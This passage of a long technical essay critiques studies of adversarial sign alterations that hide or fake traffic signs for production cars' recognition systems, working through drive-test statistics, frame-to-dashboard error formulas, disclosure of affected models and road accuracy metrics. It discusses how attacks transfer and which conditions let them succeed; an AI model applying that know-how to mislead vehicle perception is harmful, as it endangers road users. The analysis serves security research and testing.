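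The averages of 51.6% and 6.67% are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted frames and Wang and colleagues counted drives, in which spatial memorisation can make a sign harder to hide. The low speed also made signs harder to hide. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it had far more chances to detect the sign. The study may therefore understate how often these alterations would hide a sign at normal speeds.

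### What a hidden sign reveals about the classifier

C2 recognised the unaltered stop sign in three drives and the four other altered stop signs in 12 drives, so the two successful alterations very likely caused the failures, rather than the light or the location. C2's recognition of stop signs is sensitive to these alterations, at least under the conditions on the roof.

The reason for the sensitivity is less clear. None of the 14 signs in the study carried a patch with a meaningless pattern, so C2 may have failed because of the computed pattern or because the patch covered part of the sign. C2 recognised four altered stop signs, which is evidence against the second explanation, provided that their patches covered similar parts of the sign. Testing a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place would show which explanation is right. This control is worth running because McAfee's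 simplified alteration worked on the car without most of the computed pattern.

The two successes also do not identify the type of network in C2, because one came from a one-stage surrogate and the other from a two-stage surrogate. At least one alteration must therefore have worked on a different type of network from its surrogate. The alterations may exploit something that many networks learn from pictures of stop signs, whatever their structure.

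Nor is it known whether the detector, the classifier or the tracker failed, since the display would look the same in each case.

None of the altered 25 mph signs worked on C2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maker may have adjusted the accuracy separately for different types of sign. But the altered speed limit signs carried different patterns from the altered stop signs, and the surrogate models used to make them were trained on a different image collection. The difference in results could therefore come from how C2 recognizes each type of sign or from the alterations.

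A failed attack reveals even less about the classifier. The car may have needed only one clear view to recognise the sign, the surrogate may have been too different from the car's network, or the printed pattern may have lost some of its effect. Another alteration could still work on the same function. The 28 failures are good evidence that published hiding attacks don't generally work on recent cars, but they are not evidence that the classifiers in C1, C3 and C4 are robust, because nobody designed an alteration for those classifiers.

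### What three drives can establish

Suppose an alteration hides the sign in a share p of all drives under the test conditions. If the drives are independent, the chance of three successes in three drives is p³. This chance is 5% when p is 36.8% and smaller when p is lower, so three successes give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 36.8% on the true rate. For three failures, the same calculation with 1 − p gives an upper bound of 63.2%.

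An alteration with a recorded success rate of 100% might therefore work in fewer than two drives out of five, and one with a rate of 0% might work in three out of five. One success in one drive, as in the trial by Jia and colleagues, gives a lower bound of only 5% on the true success rate.

Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for individual combinations, because all three results in each combination are the same, so the variance is zero, and statistical tests generally divide by the standard deviation. This is a problem for a t-test, which estimates the standard deviation from the data, but not for an exact binomial test, which calculates how likely the observed number of successes would be if the true rate had some chosen value. Wang and colleagues list a binomial test among those they used for the overall rate.

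The next table shows such a calculation, which uses the transfer rate from each original paper as the chance of hiding the sign in one drive.

| Method | Published transfer rate | Chance of no success in three drives | Chance of three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 18.9% | 53% | 0.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 16% | 10% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 89.8% | 0.1% | 72% |

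For the 2018 method, three failures are the most likely result at the published rate, so they are almost no evidence against it. The method's one success is more surprising. For the method of Jia and colleagues, even one combination with no success in three drives would be very unlikely at the published rate, yet all ten combinations that used the method had none. The published rates are not per drive, so this calculation does not refute the original papers. It does rule out a conclusion readers might draw from them, that the alteration would hide a sign in nine drives out of ten.

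The altered sign can also be compared with the unaltered one. For each successful combination, C2 missed the altered stop sign in three drives and recognised the unaltered one in three. If the alteration had made no difference and C2 had missed the sign in three of the six drives by chance, the probability that all three misses fell on the altered sign would be 1 in 20. C2 also recognised four other altered stop signs, and if their 12 drives count as additional controls, the probability falls to 1 in 816. Multiplying by 30, to allow for the number of combinations in which such a result could have turned up, gives just under 4%. This figure is rough because the controls were chosen after the results were known, but it supports the view that the two successes were not luck.

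Wang and colleagues also doubt that a few more drives would have changed the results, because each drive already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. This argument is fairly strong for the two successes, where C2 missed the sign at every chance in three consecutive drives. It is weaker for the failures, where a single detection in each drive may have decided the result. All three drives used the same print, the same car and nearly the same light. Their agreement shows that the result was repeatable under those conditions, but it could be different on another day or with another car of the same model.

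Wang and colleagues report that the overall rate of 6.67% is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.02, but do not state which rate they tested it against. A t-test of the 90 drives against a rate of zero gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, which is consistent with their report. However, such a test would add nothing, because one hidden sign is enough to show that the rate is not zero. The test would also treat the 90 drives as independent, although the three drives within each combination always gave the same result.

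### Why 6.67% is not a rate for cars on the road

The 30 combinations are all those that the chosen cars, signs, methods and surrogates allowed, not a random sample from a larger group. The percentage depends on what one counts, and it would also have been different if Wang and colleagues had included another method or borrowed another car. Without Jia and colleagues' method, for example, it would have been 10%.

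| What one counts | Affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 2 of 30 | 6.7% |
| Combinations with a stop sign | 2 of 12 | 16.7% |
| Combinations with a speed limit sign | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Recognition functions | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Cars | 1 of 4 | 25% |

All of these figures correctly describe the same drives. The last row is closest to showing whether an attacker could find a sign that fools a given car, while the first row is closer to showing whether a published attack will work on a car it has not been tried on. None of the figures predicts how often drivers will encounter a hidden sign, which depends mostly on how many altered signs there are.

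Wang and colleagues estimate that their results generalise to at least 33.2% of the TSR systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divide the combined sales of five brands, about 4.4 million vehicles, by an upper estimate of 13.3 million vehicles with TSR. But they tested cars from only four of the five brands and do not reveal which four. Without Toyota, the largest of the five, the share would be about 19%, and without Mazda, the smallest, about 30%. The calculation also counts every vehicle these brands sold, whether or not it had TSR.

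Even a correct market share would not justify the generalisation. To generalise from a sample, a researcher has to select it so that each member of the population has a known chance of inclusion. Wang and colleagues tested the cars they could borrow or rent, one model per brand. One model does not represent the brand's other models, which may have different cameras, suppliers and software. If it did, the Tesla in the trial by Sato and colleagues would represent 3.8% of the market, which is the maximum share Wang and colleagues credit to that trial.

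Even if the four cars were a random sample, one affected car out of four would give one-sided 95% bounds of 1.3% and 75.1% on the share of affected models, which is too wide a range to say whether the problem is rare or common. Without any assumption about sampling, the tests still show that a hiding attack can work on a recent car and that the published attacks do not work on all recent cars.

### A later test with ten drives

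A test published in November 2025 produced a much higher success rate, but with a different kind of attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to design pictures that a recogniser classifies as a sign but most people do not. They tested the pictures on production cars of two leading brands, which they do not name. One picture imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and another a "Children Crossing" sign.

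The researchers drove past each picture ten times on a sunny afternoon, with it either directly ahead or off to the side. A person in the back seat watched the displays. Between drives, they moved the car away from the site so that the sign from the previous drive would not stay in its memory. Across all scenarios, the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of drives.

If all ten drives succeed, the lower bound on the true rate is 74.1%, about twice the bound for three out of three. But the rate covers only two cars, two types of sign and one afternoon. The test is also not fully independent of the earlier study, since Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen worked on both.

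The 97% is consistent with the 6.67%. An alteration meant to hide a sign from a car with spatial memorisation has to work during the whole approach, whereas a false sign may need to be recognised only once. Ma and colleagues also used a new method, which transferred to other research models far better than earlier appearing attacks did.

When an attack makes a sign appear rather than disappear, it can be unclear whether the car was wrong, since a car that reports a stop sign has hardly failed if people see one too. Ma and colleagues asked 121 participants whether they saw a real sign of the relevant type in various images. Only 21% said yes for the new pictures, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. For images in the style of those by Sato and colleagues, the share was 26% without the word "STOP" and 68% with it. The 73% that Sato and colleagues measured on the Tesla would therefore be less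 worrying to the extent that people also recognised signs in their prints.

Other recent studies did not test cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested research classifiers on altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from various distances and angles. *Invisible Reflections* (2024), a study of infrared laser light, used two recognition architectures and four cameras. Such experiments show that an alteration still works when printed or captured through a real lens, but they do not test the tracking, memory and display rules of a production car.

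### Repeating the tests

Anyone repeating the study by Wang and colleagues would first have to guess the cars. The researchers list five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. A team that tested all five and could not hide a stop sign from any of them would not know whether the original result was wrong or the affected car had changed.

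The altered signs are another source of uncertainty. None of the three groups that developed the attacks had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the groups. They then compared the rebuilt attacks with the originals on the same surrogate models at the same distances.

| Method | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate of the rebuilt attack |
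|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

On this measure, the rebuilt attacks are about as strong as the originals or stronger, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the 28 failures. They still could, because two alterations that mislead a surrogate equally often may transfer to other networks at different rates.

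Because the third method failed in their tests, Wang and colleagues conclude that the success Jia and colleagues reported does not generalise to other cars. But the two tests differed in more than the car. Jia and colleagues altered a 40 sign and designed the alteration on a detector trained on Chinese road scenes, while Wang and colleagues used American signs and image collections suited to them. This failure shows that the method does not work everywhere, but it does not show whether the original alteration would still work on the original car.

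Even the right car may now behave differently. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars about the results so that they could correct any fault. If the maker of C2 has done so, an updated car should not reproduce the result. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs to know the software version as well as the model and year, and should ideally use a car that still has the old version.

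McAfee's trial shows that results can change a lot between camera generations. Its researchers also tried a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera, and the alteration did not appear to mislead it. They describe this testing as very limited, so the bounds for small numbers of drives apply here too. Mobileye said its more recent versions handled such cases. But the older cars stayed on the road, and neither Mobileye nor Tesla announced plans to correct them.

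### Whether to name the cars

Ma and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, kept the cars anonymous as part of their disclosure to the makers. But McAfee named Tesla and Mobileye when it published its findings on 19 February 2020, after informing Tesla on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October.

Anonymity prevents an attacker from learning which car to target before the maker has had time to correct the fault. It may also make companies more willing to talk to researchers, who need their help to find out which step failed. And it avoids an unfair comparison between brands. C2 failed on two altered signs in three drives each, but nobody knows how the dozens of models that Wang and colleagues did not test would have performed. If C2 were named, its maker could lose customers to a competitor whose cars have the same weakness, or even the same supplier.

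But the agreement mainly harms people who had no part in it. Owners of C2 cannot find out that the stop sign display in their car may be unreliable. Regulators and rating bodies cannot check whether the maker has fixed the fault, unless someone tells them privately. Other researchers cannot repeat the test without guessing the model. The makers of the three cars on which no attack worked get no credit, and the fifth car on the list is under suspicion although nobody tested it.

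Secrecy also gives limited protection here. An attacker who rents five cars can find out which one is affected, and someone who puts up an altered sign on a public road may not care which car it misleads.

The case for anonymity is strongest in the first months after the discovery and weakens once the maker has corrected the fault or decided not to. An agreement could therefore set a date after which the researchers may publish the model, the software version and the maker's response. Until then, they could identify the car in confidence to the authority that approved it. Publication would have to include the number of drives and the bounds on the failure rate, because readers will otherwise take three failures out of three to mean that the car always fails.

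## How errors in single camera frames become errors on the dashboard

Most published success rates for altered signs are model-level rates. Researchers film the approach to a sign, run a recogniser on the frames and report the share it gets wrong. Drivers experience the system-level rate, which is how often the car shows the wrong result when it matters. The two rates can differ greatly in a car with spatial memorisation, because the car needs only a brief view of a sign to store it.

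An attack with an average per-frame success rate of 50% can have a system-level rate of 0% if it hides a sign and 100% if it makes a false one appear. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a real or false sign. The attack succeeds in none of the frames in the first half of the approach and all of them in the second. A hiding attack always fails because the car detects the sign in the first half and remembers it. An appearing attack always works because the car detects the false sign in the second half and displays it.

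### Dividing the approach into stretches

To convert one kind of rate into the other, Wang and colleagues derived two formulas, which they call SysHA (for hiding attacks) and SysAA (for appearing attacks). Let d be the distance over which the recogniser can detect the unaltered sign, v the speed of the car, and t the shortest time for which the car must detect a sign in order to memorise it. In the time t, the car covers a distance of vt, so the approach contains

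m = d / (vt)

stretches of that length, and each gives the car one opportunity to memorise the sign. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with d = 30 m and t = 1 s, each stretch is 13.4 m long and m is 2.24. It does not have to be a whole number.

A hiding attack has to succeed in every stretch, since one failure lets the car memorise the sign. If success in each stretch is independent of the others, the chance of hiding the sign is the product of the success rates for all the stretches. An appearing attack needs to succeed in only one stretch, so under the same assumption its chance of success is 1 minus the product of the failure rates.

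Researchers rarely measure rates for stretches of length vt, because this length changes with the speed and the car. They divide the distance d into n equal segments, for example six segments of 5 m, and measure a rate for each. Let f₁ to fₙ be these rates, meaning the share of frames in each segment in which the attack succeeds. A segment contains m/n stretches, so its rate enters the product m/n times, which gives an exponent:

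SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

A hiding attack succeeds in a frame if the recogniser does not detect the real sign, and an appearing attack succeeds if the recogniser reports the false one.

If all segments have the same rate x, the formulas simplify to SysHA = x^m and SysAA = 1 − (1 − x)^m. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding attacks succeed in 3.1% of approaches and appearing attacks in 96.9%. The gap is widest at x = 0.5, where it is 50 percentage points for m = 2 and 93.8 for m = 5. It is smaller when the attack nearly always or nearly never works on single frames. At x = 0.9 and m = 2, it is 18 points. Wang and colleagues chose values of m from 2 to 5 because a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds.

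### One attack worked through

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to printed stop signs that they recorded outdoors. One of the signs used RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and they tested it on the same model that had served to design it. The recogniser missed the sign in these shares of frames:

| Distance from the sign | Frames in which the sign stayed hidden |
|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% |
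| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% |

The six rates average 56.8%, and their product is 0.0065. At 30 mph with t = 1 s, the exponent m/n is 2.24/6, or 0.373, and 0.0065 to the power of 0.373 is 0.15, so the alteration would hide the sign in about 15% of approaches. If the car needs only half a second to memorise a sign, m doubles and the result falls to 2.3%. At 60 mph with t = 1 s, the result would be 39%, because a faster car has fewer opportunities to detect the sign.

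The segment from 5 to 10 m lowers the attack's system-level success rate the most. If the recogniser had missed the sign in every frame there, the average rate would have risen from 56.8% to 71.8%, but the system-level rate at 30 mph and t = 1 s would have more than doubled, from 15% to 36%. Because the system-level rate is a product of the segment rates, a rate of zero in any segment would make it zero.

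Since nobody outside the makers knows t, Wang and colleagues averaged SysHA over 20 values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. They report 6.6% for RP2, but applying the formula directly to the six rates gives about 5%. This is probably because they take the ordinary average of the rates when a stretch spans several segments, while the formula in effect takes the geometric mean, which is never higher.

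### Recalculated rates for earlier attacks

The same calculation lowers the success rates of all three hiding methods tested on cars. Wang and colleagues ran it for each method's surrogate model and for six other recognition models, three with one-stage designs and three with two-stage or similar designs.

| Hiding method | Own model, average over frames | Own model, SysHA | Six other models, average over frames | Six other models, SysHA |
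|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (RP2) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the methods have a higher SysHA on unfamiliar models than on their own, even though they hide the sign in fewer frames. This is partly because the figures in the last column are averages over six models. If an alteration hides a sign in 80% of stretches for one model and never for another, its average rate is 40%. Over two stretches, it succeeds in 64% of approaches with the first model and in none with the second, an average of 32%, whereas squaring the average rate would give only 16%. Similarly, putting RP2's average rates for the six models into the formula gives 4 or 5%, not the published 14.5%. The published figure therefore does not describe a typical model. It probably combines some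 models that the attack fools quite often with others that it almost never fools. That would fit the results from the cars, where each combination of car and sign gave the same result in all three drives.

Across the three methods, the rate on other models falls from 39.1% to 12.6%. Wang and colleagues consider this similar to the low success rate on their four cars, and conclude that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for it. The fall is in the right direction, but the match is weaker than it seems, because the 12.6% applies to speeds of 25 to 35 mph and the cars drove at 5 mph. At 5 mph, a car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 m. If each second were independent, an attack with a 39.1% success rate per second would succeed in all of them about three times in a million approaches. The two alterations that hid a stop sign from C2 in every drive must therefore either have worked on nearly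 every frame or have violated the assumption of independence.

For appearing attacks, the conversion from frame errors to dashboard errors goes the other way. Zhao and colleagues developed both hiding and appearing attacks, and their hiding attack looks stronger when judged by frames.

| Zhao and colleagues | Hiding, average over frames | SysHA | Appearing, average over frames | SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
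| Own model | 87.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Six other models | 38.9% | 12.4% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The system-level rates reverse the ranking. A change to an attack can also raise its average success over frames while barely changing its system-level rate. Zhao and colleagues refined one attack to make a false sign work at more distances, which raised the average over frames from 67.6% to 82.8%. The system-level rate, SysAA, rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded at some point during almost every approach.

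If the recogniser has a 50% chance of accepting a picture in each of five independent stretches, it has a 97% chance of accepting it in at least one, which is the rate that Ma and colleagues measured for false signs.

### Why appearing is at least as easy as hiding

For the same rates f₁ to fₙ, SysAA is never lower than SysHA as long as m is at least 1. To prove this, let G be the geometric mean of these rates and H the geometric mean of their complements, 1 − f₁ to 1 − fₙ. Then SysHA is G^m and SysAA is 1 − H^m.

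A geometric mean is never greater than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so G is at most the average of the rates and H is at most the average of the complements. These two averages add up to 1, so G + H is at most 1. Because G and H lie between 0 and 1, raising them to a power of 1 or more cannot increase them. G^m + H^m is therefore also at most 1, so G^m is at most 1 − H^m.

Wang and colleagues state the theorem without the condition on m. They prove it by listing every combination of segments in which the attack could succeed or fail and adding up the probabilities. This works only if f^(m/n) and (1 − f)^(m/n) add up to 1 in each segment, which generally requires m to equal n. The theorem still holds for other values of m that are at least 1, but not for values below 1. For example, with x = 0.5 and m = 0.5, SysHA is 71% and SysAA is 29%.

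If m is below 1, the car passes the sign before it has had time to memorise it. With a detection distance of 30 m and t = 1 s, this happens above 67 mph. The formulas don't describe a realistic system above that speed, because the car would miss genuine signs too. Production systems presumably detect signs from further away on motorways, so they would reach this limit only at higher speeds.

### How independent the stretches are

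The formulas multiply rates, which is valid only if the stretches are independent. If an alteration instead works on either the whole approach or none of it, depending on the light that day, the results change. At a rate of 0.5, hiding and appearing would both succeed in 50% of approaches, whereas the formulas give 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for appearing.

Real recognisers are between these extremes. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested how errors on traffic signs accumulate over successive images. They took series of photographs from a public German collection, each showing one sign as a car approached it, and added realistic combinations of rain, darkness, haze, dirt on the sign or a steamed-up lens. Most of these conditions stayed the same throughout a series. Their classifier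 was wrong on 7.89% of the single images. When they instead chose the most frequent label for each sign so far, the error was 3.69% after ten images.

If the errors had been independent, ten votes would have reduced the error to less than 0.1%, since at least half of the images would have had to be wrong for the vote to fail. The vote removed only about half of the errors. Groß and colleagues found "strong dependencies" between the errors in a series and attribute them to conditions that change slowly or not at all. When they estimated the uncertainty of the combined result by multiplying the uncertainties of the single images, as SysHA does with rates, the estimates were highly overconfident. However, their images were only fractions of a second apart, and the weather was artificial. Errors in different one-second stretches probably depend on each other less.

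*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes the same problem in lidar detection of other vehicles. A black car absorbs much of the laser light, so a detector that misses it once is likely to miss it again. The paper proposes giving each tracked object a hidden state, "detectable" or not, that affects its chance of detection for as long as the state lasts. A sign that is faded or behind a branch would be a similar case.

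### How long the car needs

The memory experiment gives only an upper limit for t, because a one-second view, the shortest tested, was enough for three of the cars. The projection experiments of Nassi and colleagues suggest lower values, between 0.1 and 0.42 seconds, but the time that produces a response may differ from the time needed to store a sign.

For the RP2 sign at 30 mph, SysHA is 15% at t = 1 s, 1.1% at 0.42 s and less than one in a hundred million at 0.1 s. The last figure is not credible because it comes from multiplying probabilities for 22 successive tenths of a second as if they were independent, although the car's view of the sign hardly changes from one to the next. The product becomes less reliable as t gets shorter.

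The formulas also use the share of successful frames in a stretch as the chance of success for the whole stretch. This works if the recogniser is either right or wrong throughout a stretch. But suppose the camera runs at 20 frames a second and the recogniser has an independent 50% chance of detecting the sign in each frame. If the car needs a full second of unbroken detection, the chance of getting it in a given second is about one in a million, so the sign almost always stays hidden. If one detected frame is enough, the sign has only about a one-in-a-million chance of staying hidden for a second. SysHA uses 50% as the chance of success in both cases.

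*The missing link* (2021), on how a developer could argue that an automated car's perception software is safe, is more cautious about this step. It requires an explicit "linking expression" between errors in single frames and the sequences of errors that cause harm. The expression can change with the conditions, because rain or darkness can alter how the errors are related. SysHA and SysAA are also linking expressions, but each has the same form in all conditions.

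*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports looking at how errors are distributed over time and not just at their average rate. It simulated an automated car following another vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap without detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

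### When a later reading replaces an earlier one

Both formulas assume that a memorised sign stays in memory until the car passes it. The memory experiment supports this for a sign that disappears, but not for one that the car first reads as 35 and then, closer up, as 25.

For such a misread sign, neither formula applies. The chance of a wrong display equals the error rate in the furthest stretch if the first reading counts, or in the nearest stretch if the last one does. Suppose a car misreads a worn sign in 60% of distant views and 5% of close ones, and always reads some number. The driver would see the wrong limit in 60% of approaches under the first rule and 5% under the second. If the car stored both readings as separate signs, the result would depend on the display software.

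This also matters for hiding attacks, but less. A car that has detected a stop sign would have to treat later missed detections as evidence that the sign is gone, and C2, C3 and C4 did not do that even after a minute. Appearing attacks are more vulnerable, because a good close-up view could lead the car to reject a false sign it had accepted from a distance.

### Missed signs and false signs in ordinary traffic

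Nothing in the formulas requires anyone to have altered a sign, so the same arithmetic shows what spatial memorisation does with ordinary errors.

Suppose a recogniser misses a genuine sign in 20% of stretches. Over five independent stretches, the car misses the sign altogether in 0.2⁵ of cases, or 0.03%. Suppose the recogniser also misreads a roadside object as a speed limit in 2% of stretches. Over five stretches, the car shows a false limit in 1 − 0.98⁵ of cases, or 9.6%. Although the recogniser misses signs ten times as often as it reads false ones, the dashboard shows a false limit about 300 times as often as it omits a genuine sign.

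These figures depend on the assumption of independence as much as those for attacks do. The next table compares them with the figures under two other assumptions that have the same rates per stretch. In the middle row, 5% of the signs are so poor that the car can never read them, and 1% of the objects look so much like a sign that the car always mistakes them for one. The remaining errors are independent.

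| Relation between stretches | Missed signs | False signs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 9.6% |
| Some permanent causes | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Fully dependent | 20% | 2% |

Assuming independence therefore makes the car look better at detecting signs than it is, and worse at ignoring other objects. The middle row is only an example, but it is closer to the findings of Groß and colleagues than the other two rows are. In that row, the car shows the two kinds of error about equally often, although one is ten times as common as the other within a stretch.

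A maker can reduce false signs, but miss more real ones, by making the car wait longer before it accepts a sign. If t doubles in the independent case and the rates per stretch stay the same, the approach has only 2.5 stretches. False signs then fall from 9.6% to 4.9%, while missed signs rise from 0.03% to 1.8%. In practice, false readings that flicker would also become rarer within each stretch, so false signs would fall further. A tester who counted only missed signs would see the car get worse after this change.

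False readings also have more opportunities to occur, because a car passes far more objects that it could mistake for a speed limit sign than real ones, and a lorry ahead can stay in view for minutes. If the recogniser misread a sticker on the lorry in 2% of one-second stretches, and each stretch were independent of the others, the chance of at least one false reading in a minute would be about 70%.

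Testers should therefore give false readings as much attention as missed signs, even when a supplier's figures for single frames suggest that false readings are rare. Checking whether genuine signs appear on the dashboard does not measure false readings. Testers also need to drive repeatedly past places where no new limit applies, including some with objects that resemble signs. If an object produces a false limit in 9.6% of independent drives, three drives have only a 26% chance of revealing it, and about 30 are needed for a 95% chance.

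## Measuring accuracy on ordinary roads

Testers can measure the system-level rate directly by driving a car on public roads and comparing its display with the legal limit. Distance-based accuracy is the share of the distance driven during which the displayed speed limit was correct:

distance-based accuracy = distance with the correct limit displayed / total distance

Event-based accuracy is the share of speed limit changes after which the car displayed the correct new limit:

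event-based accuracy = changes followed by the correct limit / all changes

In a British study of three cars, the first measure was 8 to 17 percentage points higher than the second for each car.

### Establishing the true limit

Both measures require the tester to know the legal limit at every point on the route. A commercial map is a poor source because the car may use the same map, and a wrong limit shown on the display would then count as correct. A safer method is to survey the route, note the position of every sign, and film the road during each drive, since road works can change a limit overnight.

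Testers can't always determine the speed limit from signs alone. In England, a road with regular street lights has a 30 mph limit unless signs show a different one. Other limits depend on the time. Time-restricted limits, such as those in school zones, caused some of the trouble described in the University of Queensland's (2026) account of 100 days with Tesla's supervised self-driving system. To know which limit applies in a school zone, the tester needs the time of day and the school calendar as well as the sign.

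To log the display, the tester can point a second camera at the dashboard and stamp both recordings with satellite time and position. A reviewer then marks each moment in the dashboard recording when the displayed limit changed. The reviewer should preferably not know the true limit, because someone who expects a 30 may see one in a blurred picture.

The tester also has to set scoring rules before the drive, and these can change the result considerably. Suppose a car shows the right limit for 340 km, a wrong one for 20 km and nothing for 40 km. Its distance-based accuracy is 85% if an empty display counts as an error and 94% if the tester leaves those 40 km out. The tester must also decide whether to count signs hidden behind branches. Missing such a sign can leave a driver who relies on the display misinformed, but it is not a fault in the recogniser, because no camera could see the sign.

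A third rule covers how long the display may take to change after the car passes a sign. Testers usually allow some delay, since a display that changes a second late is hardly wrong. With an allowance of two seconds, the car may travel 27 m past the sign at 30 mph and 63 m at 70 mph before the old limit counts as an error.

### Three cars in Britain

For a study published in June 2026, Thatcham Research drove an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for more than three weeks. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, the cars covered a little over 4,500 miles in total on a wide variety of roads. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds. According to Autocar, it counted a change in the speed limit as an error if the car displayed the wrong limit or missed the change.

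| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the 90% accuracy by distance that EU approval rules require. Measured by events, the MG was wrong after about one change in four and the BMW after one in ten. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by events, which only the BMW reached.

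The comparison with the EU threshold is rough, because nothing required these cars to reach 90% on British roads. Awan and Autocar both describe ISA as mandatory in new British cars, but *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, a comment by the motoring organisation RAC on the start of the EU requirement in 2024, noted that the United Kingdom had no such rule.

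The press coverage gives percentages but not the number of limit changes, which the precision of the event-based figures depends on. If each car drove 1,500 miles and met a change every two miles, it met 750 changes, and the 95% margin would be about 3 points either way for the MG and 2 for the BMW. The ranking of the three cars would be secure, but the BMW's 90.3% would be too close to 90% to show whether its true rate is above or below that. With only 100 changes per car, the 8-point gap between the MG and the Tesla could easily be chance. Repeated drives past the same signs would widen the margins further, because a car that misreads a sign once will probably misread it again.

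Autocar also reports Thatcham's view that the three systems are representative of 10% of those in new cars. This claim has the same weakness as the market share Wang and colleagues calculated, because one car may not represent others with a related system.

Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Thatcham Research* describes Thatcham as a non-profit centre that the motor insurance industry set up in 1969 and still funds, mainly to contain the cost of claims. Thatcham also plans to use the results in its new Vehicle Risk Rating for insurers, and a finding that official approval misses important faults makes such a rating more useful. Thatcham therefore has an interest in the results, though this is not an obvious source of bias against any one car. It named the cars, so anyone can check the results by renting the same model, such as an MG ZS.

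### Why the two measures diverge

Suppose a tester drives 400 km and passes 200 speed limit changes. The car misses 50 of them, and each time it displays the wrong limit for 0.7 km before correcting itself, perhaps at a repeater sign. The display is wrong for a total of 35 km, so the car's distance-based accuracy is 91.25%. It got 150 of the 200 changes right, so its event-based accuracy is 75%. These figures are close to those of the MG.

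If every wrong display follows a missed change, the relation between the measures is

share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of an error / average distance between changes)

In the example, the limit changes every 2 km on average, so 25% × 0.7/2 gives 8.75%. The two measures agree only if a typical error lasts as long as a typical stretch between changes. Most errors are shorter, so distance-based accuracy is usually higher.

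Dividing the share of distance wrong by the share of changes wrong gives the average length of an error as a fraction of the distance between changes. This ratio is 0.34 for the MG (8.7% divided by 25.7%), about 0.17 for the BMW and 0.12 for the Tesla. If the limit changed every 2 km, the MG would have needed nearly 700 m to recover from an error and the Tesla about 230 m. The Tesla missed many changes but corrected itself faster than the MG, which missed even more. These ratios are upper estimates, because some of the wrong distance may have come from false readings between changes.

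The choice of route affects the two measures differently. A long stretch of road with a single limit barely tests how well the car reads signs, but it can raise distance-based accuracy. If the tester in the example adds 400 km of such motorway and the car displays the limit correctly throughout, distance-based accuracy rises from 91.25% to 95.6%, while event-based accuracy stays at 75%.

### What each measure hides

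A car with a frozen display can score well when accuracy is measured by distance. For example, a country route might have a 60 mph limit, dropping to 30 mph in villages that make up a tenth of the distance. A car that always displays 60 would score 90%, although it would be wrong in every village, where the limit matters most to pedestrians. Short stretches such as school zones hardly affect the score.

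Event-based accuracy would only partly reveal this car's failure. Its frozen display is wrong at the start of each village and correct again at the end, so the car gets half of the changes right without reading any signs. A tester can correct for this by separately reporting changes to a lower limit, on which this car would score 0%.

A strict event-based measure ignores false readings on roads where the limit does not change, because they are not events. The distance-based measure includes them but gives them very little weight. A car on a 40 mph road that displays 10 for five seconds covers about 90 m in that time, so one such error in every 100 km lowers distance-based accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even if it makes the car brake hard. Thatcham reported readings of limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 10 and 100 mph, separately from the two percentages. A count of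 false changes per 100 km would be a useful third measure.

Both measures also count a limit that is 10 mph too high the same as one that is 40 mph too low. The BMW was wrong after 9.7% of changes and the Tesla after 17.4%, but Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph and the BMW by much more. If the BMW's errors averaged more than about 18 mph, its average error per change would be larger than the Tesla's, reversing their ranking. The direction of the errors matters too, because a limit that is too high encourages speeding and one that is too low causes needless warnings.

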